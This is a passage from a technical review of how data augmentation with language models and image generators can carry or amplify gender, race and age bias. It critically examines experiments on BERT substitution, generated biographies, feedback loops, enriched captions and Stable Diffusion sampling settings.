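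Both studies used the same six datasets, mostly of reviews, opinions and questions, and measured only accuracy. No published experiment seems to measure social bias in data altered this way, or in a classifier trained on it. In one of Kobayashi's examples, changing the label from positive to negative changed the words the model predicted in place of "fantastic" but hardly changed those for "actors", which suggests that the label would do little to prevent such bias.

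Developers also use the method on data about social groups. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports that BERT's substitutions improved accuracy and F1 on hate speech but lowered accuracy on a set of questions from 86.3% to 86.1%. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) warns that the label-conditioned version of BERT may not preserve labels when training data is scarce. In hate speech detection, a hostile sentence about a religious group could then be labeled "harmless".

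The closest experiment uses Bias in Bios, the collection of online biographies from which Steed and colleagues had a model predict occupations. Each biography has a profession and a gender, male or female, as labels. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, give figures for their test set that imply that about 91% of the nurses are women and 90% of the rappers are men, while the journalists are almost evenly split. A common measure of bias on this dataset is the difference in how often a classifier recognises men and women who have the same profession $c$:

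$$g_c = P(\hat{y}=c \mid y=c,\ \text{man}) - P(\hat{y}=c \mid y=c,\ \text{woman})$$

In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on two versions of each biography. They made the second version in different ways, including having RoBERTa replace some words. They also added a term to the training objective that pulls together the model's representations of men and women in the same profession. With this term, the gaps between men and women shrank however the second version was made. Because the term is designed to shrink these gaps, the result does not show whether RoBERTa's substitutions had widened them. Training an ordinary classifier on Bias in Bios with and without the substitutions and comparing $g_c$ would test this.

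Experiments with generative models are only indirect evidence about word substitution. A generative model writes most or all of a text, so it has many more opportunities to add a stereotype than a program that changes one or two words. But a single substitution can still do damage. If someone wrote "he has worked as a nurse for ten years" and the program hides "he", BERT may well write "she", and the dataset loses one of its few examples of a male nurse. If the next sentence contains "his", BERT will probably restore "he". The effect therefore depends on which words the program hides. The evidence is also indirect because most of the experiments below train the same model that wrote the text, whereas BERT usually supplies words for a separate classifier.

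### Bias inheritance

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "bias inheritance" for bias that spreads or grows when a model learns from generated text. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write biographies, mixed them with human-written ones from Bias in Bios and trained the same model on the mixture. The gender experiments used 3,600 biographies from six professions, and the generated share was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Half of the human-written biographies were about men and half about women.

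Six kinds of prompt brought gender into the generated biographies:

| Information in the prompt | One person | Two colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Write about a female professor | Write about whichever is outstanding, the man or the woman |
| Gender, age and culture | Write about a 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | Write about whichever is outstanding |
| Name only | Write about a person called João | Write about whichever is outstanding |

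A seventh, neutral prompt asked for a biography of a nurse, for example, with no hint of gender.

Li and colleagues use "bias ratio" to mean the share of biographies that Llama generated, mostly in response to prompts designed to bring out bias. A ratio of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the biographies contain stereotypes, and the experiments combine the effect of stereotypes with the effect of generated text in general. Adding a set of generated biographies that people had checked and found free of stereotypes would have helped to separate the two.

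The generated biographies made the model more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's, for every kind of prompt and every share of generated text. Poorer text quality alone would probably have lowered accuracy for both. Prompts that compared two people had a stronger effect than prompts about one person.

After training on generated biographies, the model recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men with every kind of prompt except the one that compared two names.

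For hiring, the model chose 60 times for each profession from eight names, a man's and a woman's from each of four cultures. After the training, it picked Spanish names, especially men's, more often and Arabic names less often. Small changes could be due to luck, since over all 360 choices, the share of a name with a one-in-eight chance of being picked would vary by about 3.4 percentage points in either direction.

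The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities in hiring, which is the most relevant result for ordinary augmentation, where nobody asks for a stereotype. Li and colleagues attribute the disparities to gender imbalance in the neutral biographies. A shortage of women is an unlikely cause, however, because Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions, including software engineers and professors, and Spanish men still gained more than Spanish women. The way the biographies described men and women may matter more. That would fit the finding by Steed and colleagues that balancing the numbers in each occupation hardly changed a classifier's bias.

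Another experiment repeated the process over several rounds, using the neutral prompt and a 50% share of generated text. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model chose Arabic candidates less and less often. It also became less accurate at classifying biographies for both genders, so by then the training was also damaging the model in ways that had little to do with gender.

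Other models shifted in different directions. In a larger test with 89,600 biographies, GPT-4o-mini came to recommend lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and chose men less often. Four Qwen3 models shifted against women, with a salary gap that generally grew with model size, but a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifted in women's favour. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training to follow human values explains its result. Generated data seems to pass on the biases of the model that generated it, which may not match the familiar stereotype.

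The effect of generated data also depends on the task. In separate experiments on culture, Li and colleagues had Llama answer survey questions as a person from a particular culture, then trained it on a mixture of these and real answers. When 10% or 20% of the answers were generated, the model generally got better at tasks such as detecting spam and offensive language, but it got worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia and other bias against groups. A developer who tested only the first kind of task could conclude that the generated data was harmless.

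#### Three remedies

Li and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest puts a sentence before each generated text to warn that it may contain bias. The second masks names and other words that identify a group, and replaces "he" and "she" with "they". The third adds a penalty to the training objective when the generated texts differ from the human ones on average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi(x,y)] \big)^2$$

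where $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's internal vector for a question and its answer.

None of the three methods worked everywhere. The warning worked best for classifying biographies, and the penalty worked best for hiring and salaries, especially when the share of generated text was small. Masking was the weakest for gender, probably because a biography can still suggest a person's gender without names or pronouns, as the COCO captions did.

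The penalty has a different weakness, because it compares only averages. Suppose nurses and engineers are equally common in both the human and the generated texts. In the human texts, half the people in each profession are women, while in the generated texts all the nurses are women and all the engineers are men. Women make up half of both sets, so the average vectors could be very similar and the penalty close to zero despite the stereotype.

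### A simple feedback model

If every new model adds to the skew in its training data, the skew might seem bound to keep growing. Simple arithmetic shows why it can stop. Let $b_0$ be the skew in human data, such as the share of women among the people shown cooking. In each round, a share $\gamma$ of the training data comes from the previous model and the rest is new human data. Each model reproduces the skew of its training data and adds a fixed amount $a$. The skew in the next round's data is then

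$$b_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,b_0 + \gamma\,(b_t + a)$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1, the skew settles where one round's value equals the next:

$$b^* = b_0 + \frac{\gamma a}{1-\gamma}$$

The 2017 imSitu study provides realistic values: women's share of the cooking roles was 0.66, and mean amplification was 0.05. If 80% of each round's data is generated, the skew in the data rises from 0.66 to 0.70, then 0.73, then 0.76, and settles at 0.86. The model trained on that data adds another 0.05, so its output has a skew of 0.91. If 50% is generated, the skew in the data settles at only 0.71. The skew stops growing because the human data reduces it more the further it moves from 0.66.

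This model assumes that the human data never changes, although people who read generated text may start to write like it. It also assumes that $a$ is constant, which cannot be true in general. For example, with a generated share of 90%, the formula gives women 111% of the cooking roles, which is impossible. Finally, $a$ could be negative, which would put the skew below the human level.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a more general result. In their version, old data stays in the training set, and each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model. They assume that a model's average skew differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$, and that this error does not grow as the dataset gets larger. The model's skew can then never be further from the human level than

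$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With 80% of new examples labelled by the model and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.25, which matches the difference between 0.91 and 0.66 in the simple model. This is an upper bound, so the actual skew may be well below it. The proof also assumes that the inputs stay the same and only their labels change, which is reasonable for tags on photographs but less so for a language model that writes whole biographies.

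$\delta$ tends to be smaller for a model that samples its output, because always picking the most likely label can exaggerate a skew. Taori and Hashimoto tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-2 complete sentences over 13 rounds, with the model writing 80% of the new completions in each round. They compared sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely sentence, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which was above the predicted limit. They had estimated $\delta$ from the first model, and that estimate can be too low.

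With beam search, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, further below the 23% in the original text. A feedback loop can therefore move a measure below its level in the human data as well as above it.

Training GPT-2 for five times as long reduced the final number of quotation marks under beam search to 0.8. A model that has nearly memorised its training examples can behave like a sampler even when it picks the most likely output. But the longer training also made GPT-2 much worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 32 to 599. Sampling, which Kobayashi's method already uses, is a much simpler remedy.

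Taori and Hashimoto also tested the loop on gender stereotypes, using imSitu. For activities in which women filled about 70% of the roles, the first model already labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and 95% when it labelled half. In activities with mostly men, the share labelled as men also rose. The initial error was so large that the theoretical limit was above 100%, so it gave no useful protection. Most of the total increase occurred before any feedback, so a developer could have found the problem by checking the first model.

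### Fairness collapse

Proskurina and colleagues use "fairness collapse" to mean that a model trained on its own text becomes more biased before it gets worse overall. They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, using 27,752 biographies from Bias in Bios, with an equal number for each profession.

The model was first trained on the human biographies. In each later round, it generated new biographies and was trained further on them. In the seeded version, it completed a human biography from its first 30 tokens, so about 52% of the text was generated. In the few-shot version, it was given three human examples and generated a complete biography.

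To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. They then combined the gaps between men and women in all 28 professions:

$$G = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c} g_c^2}$$

They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. As a control, they trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies alone. The table gives $G$ in percentage points, with the MMLU score in brackets:

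| Further rounds | Seeded | Few-shot | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 (42.14) | 13.18 (42.14) | 13.18 (42.14) |
| 1 | 15.84 (41.97) | 16.36 (40.55) | 12.57 (40.31) |
| 2 | 15.37 (39.54) | 18.82 (38.80) | 11.31 (38.19) |
| 3 | 15.90 (35.54) | 15.64 (29.23) | 12.44 (36.29) |
| 4 | 20.37 (33.82) | 13.93 (26.85) | 12.57 (34.57) |
| 5 | 19.38 (32.08) | 13.45 (24.63) | not reported |

The first seeded round supports the claim that the gap gives an early warning, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly moved. The later rounds do not support it, because when the seeded gap peaked in round four, the model had already lost about half of its margin over guessing on MMLU.

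The control run is more informative than the order of events. After four rounds of training on human text, the MMLU score had fallen to 34.57, almost as low as in the seeded run, but the gap was slightly smaller than at the start. So repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whether human or generated, probably caused most of the seeded model's decline in general knowledge. The gap grew when the model was trained on generated text.

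The few-shot gap returned to about its starting value, but by round five the model scored at chance on MMLU and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that picks professions at random has no gap between men and women, so a smaller gap can come from lower accuracy and doesn't show that the model recovered.

Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity improved while the gap grew, falling from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so this improvement is weak evidence of the model's quality.

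In another version of the experiment, the latest model wrote the biographies, but each new training run restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which limited the damage from repeated training. With few-shot generation, the gap rose to 19.66 by round four, while MMLU fell by less than three points, to 39.42, and accuracy on professions rose from 80% to 83%. These runs are the clearest evidence in the study that bias can grow while a model otherwise stays mostly intact. Proskurina and colleagues present restarting as a partial remedy because the seeded gap peaked lower with it, but with few-shot generation the gap peaked higher than it did without restarting.

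The gap also differs widely between professions, which the overall figure doesn't show. Attorneys and physicians account for about 83% of the first seeded round's increase in the sum of squared gaps. The increase lasted for attorneys. The model had to choose between "attorney" and "paralegal", and by round five its recognition rate was 49 points higher for male attorneys than for female ones, up from 20.5 points before the generated text. The gap for physicians was much less stable. It rose from 5 points in round three to 44 in round four, then fell to 12 in round five. If it had been 10 points in round four, the overall gap would have been 18.7 instead of 20.37.

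Other measures of bias gave mixed results. The seeded model's score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. Its preference for stereotyped CrowS-Pairs sentences fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, with no steady trend in between. The evidence for growing bias is therefore strongest for recognising professions, the subject of the text the model trained on.

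### When a skew moves towards the model's own level

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* that bias can also fall over several generations. They started with 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, wrote five new instructions from each one, then repeated the process on its own output twice, producing 6,250 instructions in the third generation.

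Their main score is the share of instructions whose vectors are clearly closer to those of typically male instructions than to those of typically female ones, or the reverse. They chose the starting sets to have low, medium or high bias. A second score counts stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations:

| Starting set | Vector score, start to end | Pronoun score, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 0.080 to 0.109 | 0.200 to 0.342 |
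| Medium bias | 0.180 to 0.134 | 0.467 to 0.579 |
| High bias | 0.273 to 0.203 | 0.542 to 0.535 |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has its own level of bias, between about 0.11 and 0.13 on the vector score, and that the instructions' scores move towards it from above or below. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A score of 0.080 in a set of 50 represents only four instructions, so the increase in the low-bias set could easily be chance. The high-bias set still scored 0.203 after three generations, above that range. The pronoun score rose in two of the three sets and barely changed in the third.

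A small change to the feedback model can include this behaviour. Instead of adding a fixed amount, let each model move the skew a fraction $c$ of the way towards its own level $e$. The data then settles at

$$b^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,b_0 + \gamma c\,e}{(1-\gamma) + \gamma c}$$

which is a weighted average of the human skew and the model's. For example, if the human skew is 0.66, the model's own level is 0.90, 80% of the data is generated and $c$ is 0.5, the data settles at 0.82. If the model's own level were 0.50 instead, the skew would fall to about 0.55. This could also explain why generated biographies moved Llama and GPT-4o-mini in opposite directions.

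The results do not contradict those of Proskurina and colleagues, because Kattamuri and colleagues never retrained Gemma, so its level of bias stayed fixed while the instructions changed. When a model trains on its own output, its bias can change too, and the bias in the data may not settle at a stable level.

Kattamuri and colleagues also tested adding gender-swapped instructions, with phrases such as "male nurse" and "female engineer". They trained a simple classifier to predict the gender associated with each instruction, and scored bias as the difference between its probabilities for male and female. Adding the swaps lowered the average score from 0.207 to 0.018. Adding a similar number of neutral instructions instead gave a score of 0.219, so the larger dataset does not explain the improvement. Removing instructions with a high pronoun score was unreliable, because it lowered the classifier's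 score for the low-bias set but doubled it for the medium one.

The classifier's score is a doubtful measure of stereotypes, which makes the reduction of about 91% hard to interpret. Without swaps, the score was 0.424 for the low-bias set and 0.057 for the high-bias set, though a good measure should give the high-bias set the higher score. The score may mostly reflect whether the classifier was trained on equal numbers of male and female examples. Swapping makes those numbers equal by design, so it would lower the score even if the text still described male and female nurses in stereotyped ways.

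## Training experiments with generated captions and images

Like XMAI, the caption-enrichment method FuseCap uses a language model to add an object detector's output to human captions. XMAI's developers never trained a model on its output, but Hirota and colleagues trained one on FuseCap's captions.

### Captioners trained on enriched captions

The researchers generated three new sets of captions for COCO's training images, one each with FuseCap, ShareGPT4V and CapsFusion. They trained a separate copy of the captioning model BLIP on each set and a fourth on COCO's own captions, then used all four to caption COCO's validation images.

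They measured gender error, recall disparity (the gap between men and women in how reliably captions mention objects) and leakage, which depends on how well a classifier can guess gender once the gender words are hidden. For leakage, a correct guess counts for as much as the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess counts for nothing:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i r_i \qquad \text{LIC} = L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{human}}$$

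Here $p_i$ is the confidence in guess $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. COCO's human captions have a leakage score of 0 by definition. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the training captions and the second is for the captioner trained on them, with all scores multiplied by 100:

| Captions | Leakage | Gender error | Recall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
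| COCO | 0 → 5.5 | 0 → 3.1 | 7.0 → 7.8 |
| CapsFusion | 1.2 → 6.3 | 1.4 → 4.2 | 7.6 → 8.8 |
| FuseCap | 14.3 → 17.3 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 9.9 → 16.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 17.4 → 14.3 | 2.5 → 3.4 | 24.9 → 30.5 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that captioners trained on enriched captions usually amplify the bias in them. All three measures rose for the captioner trained on FuseCap captions, but leakage and gender error rose even more for the one trained on plain COCO captions, so much of the increase did not come from enrichment. Comparing the two captioners gives a better estimate of enrichment's effect. The one trained on FuseCap had 11.8 points more leakage, 1.7 points more gender error and 8.5 points more recall disparity.

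Only the ShareGPT4V captioner leaked less than its training captions. It used a much smaller vocabulary and may have dropped some gendered detail. The smaller vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the FuseCap captioner's vocabulary shrank too.

FuseCap and CapsFusion both use ChatGPT for merging, but CapsFusion gives it only a second caption from BLIP, and the result had a leakage score of just 1.2. Merging by itself therefore seems to add little leakage, and most of FuseCap's leakage probably comes from the extra detail its vision models supply. How much comes from the object detector is unknown.

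The extra detail may be accurate. If a man is wearing a tie, mentioning the tie makes his gender easier to guess, and a longer caption has room for more such clues. Leakage was higher in sets of captions that mentioned a larger share of the objects ($R^2 = 0.99$), although there were only four sets. A score of 14.3 therefore reflects both accurate description and stereotypes, in unknown proportions.

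Some of the detail was false. FuseCap's caption for a picture of a woman eating dinner added a smiling man with red hair. Of FuseCap's captions, 9.2% mentioned at least one object that was not in the image. The rate was 13.2% for the captioner trained on those captions and 4.7% for the captioner trained on plain captions.

Recall disparity is limited in a different way, since it does not show which gender gets the more complete description. ShareGPT4V, for example, mentioned handbags more reliably in images of men, contrary to what the stereotype would suggest.

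### Which way the bias runs

The leakage score doesn't show the direction of a bias either. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a woman holding a knife. The captioner may have written "woman" because it detected a knife, or "knife" because it detected a woman. The first error calls for more training images of men with knives, and the second for more images of women with other objects.

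They propose a replacement called DBAC, which applies the two-way split that Wang and Russakovsky introduced for classifiers to whole captions. To test whether gender changes the objects, it hides the gender words and computes

$$\omega = Q \cdot \frac{P(t)}{P(a)} \qquad \text{DBAC} = \frac{\omega_{\text{model}} - \omega_{\text{human}}}{\omega_{\text{model}} + \omega_{\text{human}}}$$

where $Q$ is a classifier's accuracy at guessing gender $a$, $P(t)$ is how often the captions mention object $t$, and $P(a)$ is the share of images showing that gender. For the other direction, it hides the object words and has the classifier guess the objects. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model's captions are more biased than the human ones.

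To check the measure, Nair and colleagues had BLIP caption COCO images in which they covered more and more of the people. BLIP then had to rely more on the surroundings to choose a gender word, so a good measure of that direction should rise. These are the scores, multiplied by 100:

| Measure | People visible | Partly covered | Outline covered | Whole box covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage score | 11.3 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
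| DBAC, object changes gender | 10.0 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 33.4 |

BLIP relied on the surroundings most when people were completely covered, yet anyone using the leakage score would conclude that covering them had removed the bias. The older two-way measures also rose for gender, but only DBAC rose steadily when the researchers repeated the test for race.

Nair and colleagues also found that the leakage score depends on the type of network used for the classifier. DBAC varied 60–85% less than the leakage score across several networks. This comparison may exaggerate DBAC's advantage, because they divided the variation by the average score. The leakage score is a difference that can be close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero makes small variations look large.

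They tested 13 captioners, including Anderson and colleagues' model built on the bottom-up detector, which scored 11.7 for objects changing gender and −41.8 for gender changing objects. Eight of the 13 had positive scores in the first direction, and all 13 had negative scores in the second. The Equalizer, which Burns and colleagues designed to correct gender words, lowered the first score only from 27.4 to 25.5, while the second rose from −43.7 to −8.9. This fits the examples in which the Equalizer corrected "man" to "woman" but added a bikini or replaced a motorcycle with a bench.

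The negative scores may be partly an artefact. If a captioner mentions guitars half as often as people do, for men and women alike, and $Q$ stays the same, then $\omega_{\text{model}}$ is half of $\omega_{\text{human}}$ and DBAC is −0.33. The captioner would appear to have reduced a bias when it had only mentioned guitars less often. Nair and colleagues did not apply DBAC to FuseCap's captions, so the direction of the bias there is unknown.

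### Replacing real images

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, kept the human captions and changed the images, the reverse of caption enrichment. They generated a new image from each original caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the real images with the generated ones. On COCO, they trained two captioning models. ClipCap uses CLIP to process the image, and the other, called Transformer, uses BERT to write the text.

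| Measure | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, gender leakage | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| ClipCap, skin-tone leakage | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| ClipCap, gender error | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Transformer, gender leakage | 3.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Transformer, skin-tone leakage | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
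| Transformer, gender error | 11.0 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 13.2 |

ClipCap's skin-tone leakage showed the clearest increase, nearly tripling, while its gender error fell slightly. Transformer's gender leakage doubled when a fifth of the images were generated, then fell below its starting value when all of them were. A real effect of generated images would probably not peak at 20%, so some of this change is likely to be noise. The captions also became much worse when no real images remained. ClipCap's score on CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones, fell from 102.4 with 80% generated images to 84.6 with 100%.

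Chen and colleagues also trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on about 2.8 million captioned web images and their generated replacements. They tested it on Phase, the set of web images with human labels, by measuring how often the right image was among the top five results for its caption. Going from real images only to generated images only changed the results as follows:

- **Gender.** The success rate went from 6.9% to 5.1% for images of men and from 5.7% to 5.1% for images of women, so the gap disappeared.
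- **Age.** The gap between the best and worst age groups grew from 2.9 to 4.9 points. The rate for seniors stayed at 9.1%, while the rate for adults fell from 6.3% to 4.2%.
- **Skin tone.** The lead for lighter skin moved between 1.3 and 2.2 points without a clear trend.
- **Ethnicity.** There was no clear trend here either, and some groups were tiny. The rate for Middle Eastern people rose from 6.3% to 10.4%, but with 16 images and three training runs, that is a change from three successes to five.

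When 60% of the images were generated, the gender gap closed without the model getting worse at finding men or women. The rate was 7.1% for both genders, higher than either had been with real images.

The results are less consistent for self-similarity, the average similarity between the images of one group in OpenCLIP's embedding space. A high value suggests that the model distinguishes poorly between members of that group. The gender gap on this measure halved overall, but with 20% generated images it was more than three times as large as at the start. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap as consistently shrinking.

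#### Two explanations

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results, but did not test either by experiment. One is that the original data was already skewed. COCO, for example, is skewed towards men and lighter-skinned people. If Stable Diffusion's images are skewed to a similar degree, replacing the original images with them should change little.

This could explain the flat results but not the increases and decreases. It also leaves out the role of the captions. Given a caption about a man on a bicycle, Stable Diffusion generates a man, so the original balance of men and women should mostly survive. But COCO's captions almost never mention race, so the skin tone depends on Stable Diffusion. Skin-tone bias should therefore change more than gender bias. That fits ClipCap's results, but Transformer's skin-tone leakage was the same at the end as at the start.

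The other explanation is that Stable Diffusion often blurs faces, especially in groups, and a model trained on blurred faces may learn less about what men, women or different age groups look like. This fits the smaller gender gap in retrieval. But blurring should also hide age, and the age gap in retrieval grew. The age gap in self-similarity did shrink, so blurring may have had some effect without being the main cause.

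Training on real photographs with the faces blurred would directly test whether blurred faces explain the smaller gender gap. If the gap shrank by an amount similar to that seen with generated images, blurring alone would account for the reduction. The result also matters for current systems, because any benefit from blurred faces should disappear as generators get better at drawing faces.

### Repeated generation

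Concern that generated images would exaggerate a skew predates Stable Diffusion. Jain, Manikonda and colleagues (2018), in *Imagining an Engineer*, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 13,634 photographs of engineering researchers. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first can succeed by generating only common kinds of face, because the second classifies faces as real or generated and does not directly detect which kinds are missing.

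Fifteen crowd workers judged each of 60 real and 60 generated faces. The share with mostly feminine features fell from 16.67% of the real faces to 5.08% of the generated ones, and the share who looked non-white fell from 30.91% to 13.56%. The first drop was only from 10 faces to 3. The workers also agreed poorly about skin colour (a kappa of 0.326), and the faces were only 64 pixels wide. A follow-up, *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020), likewise found that GANs underrepresented minorities, and drew them less well. Jain and colleagues did not train another model on the generated faces, so their study shows a skew in augmented data but not its effect on a downstream task.

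In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeated a training cycle for up to ten generations. In each generation, they trained a generator on the current dataset, added its images to the real ones, filtered out poor examples and trained image classifiers on the mixture. The datasets contained coloured digits, small pictures of animals and objects, and photographs in which the background predicts the object. None had labels for social groups.

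On the coloured digits, most classifiers became more accurate, and the standard measures of bias barely worsened even when the starting data linked colours to particular digits. On the small pictures, classifiers trained from scratch generally treated the subgroups more equally over time, but those that started from pretrained weights more often got worse in both accuracy and fairness. This is a concern when augmenting data for a pretrained model such as BLIP. On the photographs, the classifiers came to rely less on the background. However, the generated photographs became much less realistic in the third generation, so the backgrounds may just have become less useful as clues.

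Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture to connect these results, in which the bias $B$ is multiplied by a factor in every generation:

$$B_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_M)\big(1 + \delta_D + \delta_Q(1-q_t) + \delta_U u_t\big)\,B_t$$

Here $\gamma_M$ is the classifier's ability to resist bias, $q_t$ is the quality of the generated data, $u_t$ is how strongly the generator favours common examples, and the $\delta$ terms set how much each problem matters. Bias grows if the whole factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The researchers did not estimate these values, so the formula can fit either outcome after the fact. It also keeps a bias of zero at zero, although a generator can introduce a new bias. The feedback model for generated text can represent a new bias because it adds to the skew instead of multiplying it.

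A more recent study, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), measured demographics directly while repeatedly training a medical image generator on its own output. The share of male patients rose from 53% to 70% by the fourth generation, and patients' ages narrowed to around 60. Unless real images are added, nothing corrects such a drift. Zhang and colleagues kept real images in every generation, which may be one reason their classifiers did not all get steadily worse.

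### Sampling settings

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) showed in *How I Met Your Bias* that the same trained model can increase or reduce the skew in its data, depending on how the user runs it. Researchers usually treat the skew in Stable Diffusion's output as a fixed property of the trained model.

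The first of these settings is guidance, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt $y$ and one without it, and combines them:

$$\tilde{s} = (1+w)\,s(x; y) - w\,s(x)$$

where $s$ is the direction in which to change the image $x$, and $w$ is the strength of guidance. Each $s$ approximates the slope of a log-probability, so the combination roughly corresponds to drawing images from

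$$\tilde{p}(x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid y)^{1+w}}{p(x)^{w}}$$

Suppose 80% of a model's lawyers are men, while its images as a whole have equal numbers of men and women. With $w = 1$, the ratio of men to women among the lawyers goes from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which is 94% men. Halving BERT's sampling temperature would square the ratio in the same way. (Real samplers follow this formula only approximately.)

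Roos and colleagues tested the effect on faces where 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. With weak guidance and few steps, the generated faces followed this pattern less often than the training data did, but with strong guidance they followed it more often.

The number of steps affected the gender skew even when the researchers kept guidance fixed. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men generally rose with more steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%, while the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. The image quality score stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so a developer could use fewer steps to get a less skewed set of images with little loss of quality.

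Adding fresh noise during sampling made the output more skewed, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more rare images. They suggest that most paths from noise to image lead to the majority group, so a random jump is more likely to move a sample onto one of those paths than off one.

Chen and colleagues might therefore have gotten different results from the same generator with other settings. Newer models are not reliably better. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion with US employment statistics. On average, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points. The gaps were largest in occupations that are close to evenly split, where a generator can exaggerate a slight majority the most. Because the paper compared the images with the workforce rather than with the models' training images,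 it does not show how much of the skew the models added.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that image generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt generally produced more skewed images than those that don't. The language models may add to the skew by filling in details that a short prompt such as "A botanist" leaves out.

### Objects for men and objects for women

Image generators can also put stereotypes into pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) prompted five generators for objects such as cars, sofas and laptops, either naming only the object or adding a group, as in "car for women". They then used a multimodal model to record the colour, style and other features of each of the 8,000 images.

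The generators mostly drew sedans for men and compact cars or hatchbacks for women. Flux 2 Pro made every laptop for women rose gold. Images from prompts that named no group were most similar to images for middle-aged people and white people, and least similar to images for elderly people and women. Two of the generators drew menstrual cups when asked for "a cup for women".

Choi and colleagues report that in 26.6% of combinations of model, object and group, all 20 images were identical in some feature. This figure overstates how often a whole design was uniform. They found 852 such cases, which is 26.6% of about 3,200, but there were only 400 combinations of model, object and prompt. Counting each of eight features separately would explain the larger total. One of those features is whether the product has text on it, and it isn't a stereotype if all 20 laptops have none.

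Unlike an ordinary caption, the prompt also calls for a guess about what a group likes. The result still matters for group swapping with images. If a program changes "a man's car" to "a woman's car" and a generator redraws the picture, the car may change along with its owner. A model trained on the two pictures could then learn to associate women with small cars.

When Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt, the differences between groups fell by 30.9% on average. For GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image, the images within each group also became more alike, as they converged on a new standard design. Only Flux 2 Pro produced smaller differences between groups and more variety within them.

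### Why captions and images give different results

A captioner learns to write text like its training captions. FuseCap changes those captions, so any gendered detail in the new ones can pass directly into the captioner's output. Chen and colleagues changed only the images. Their captioners still learned to reproduce short human captions, so a stereotype in a generated image could reach the output only by changing which words the captioner associated with which visual features.

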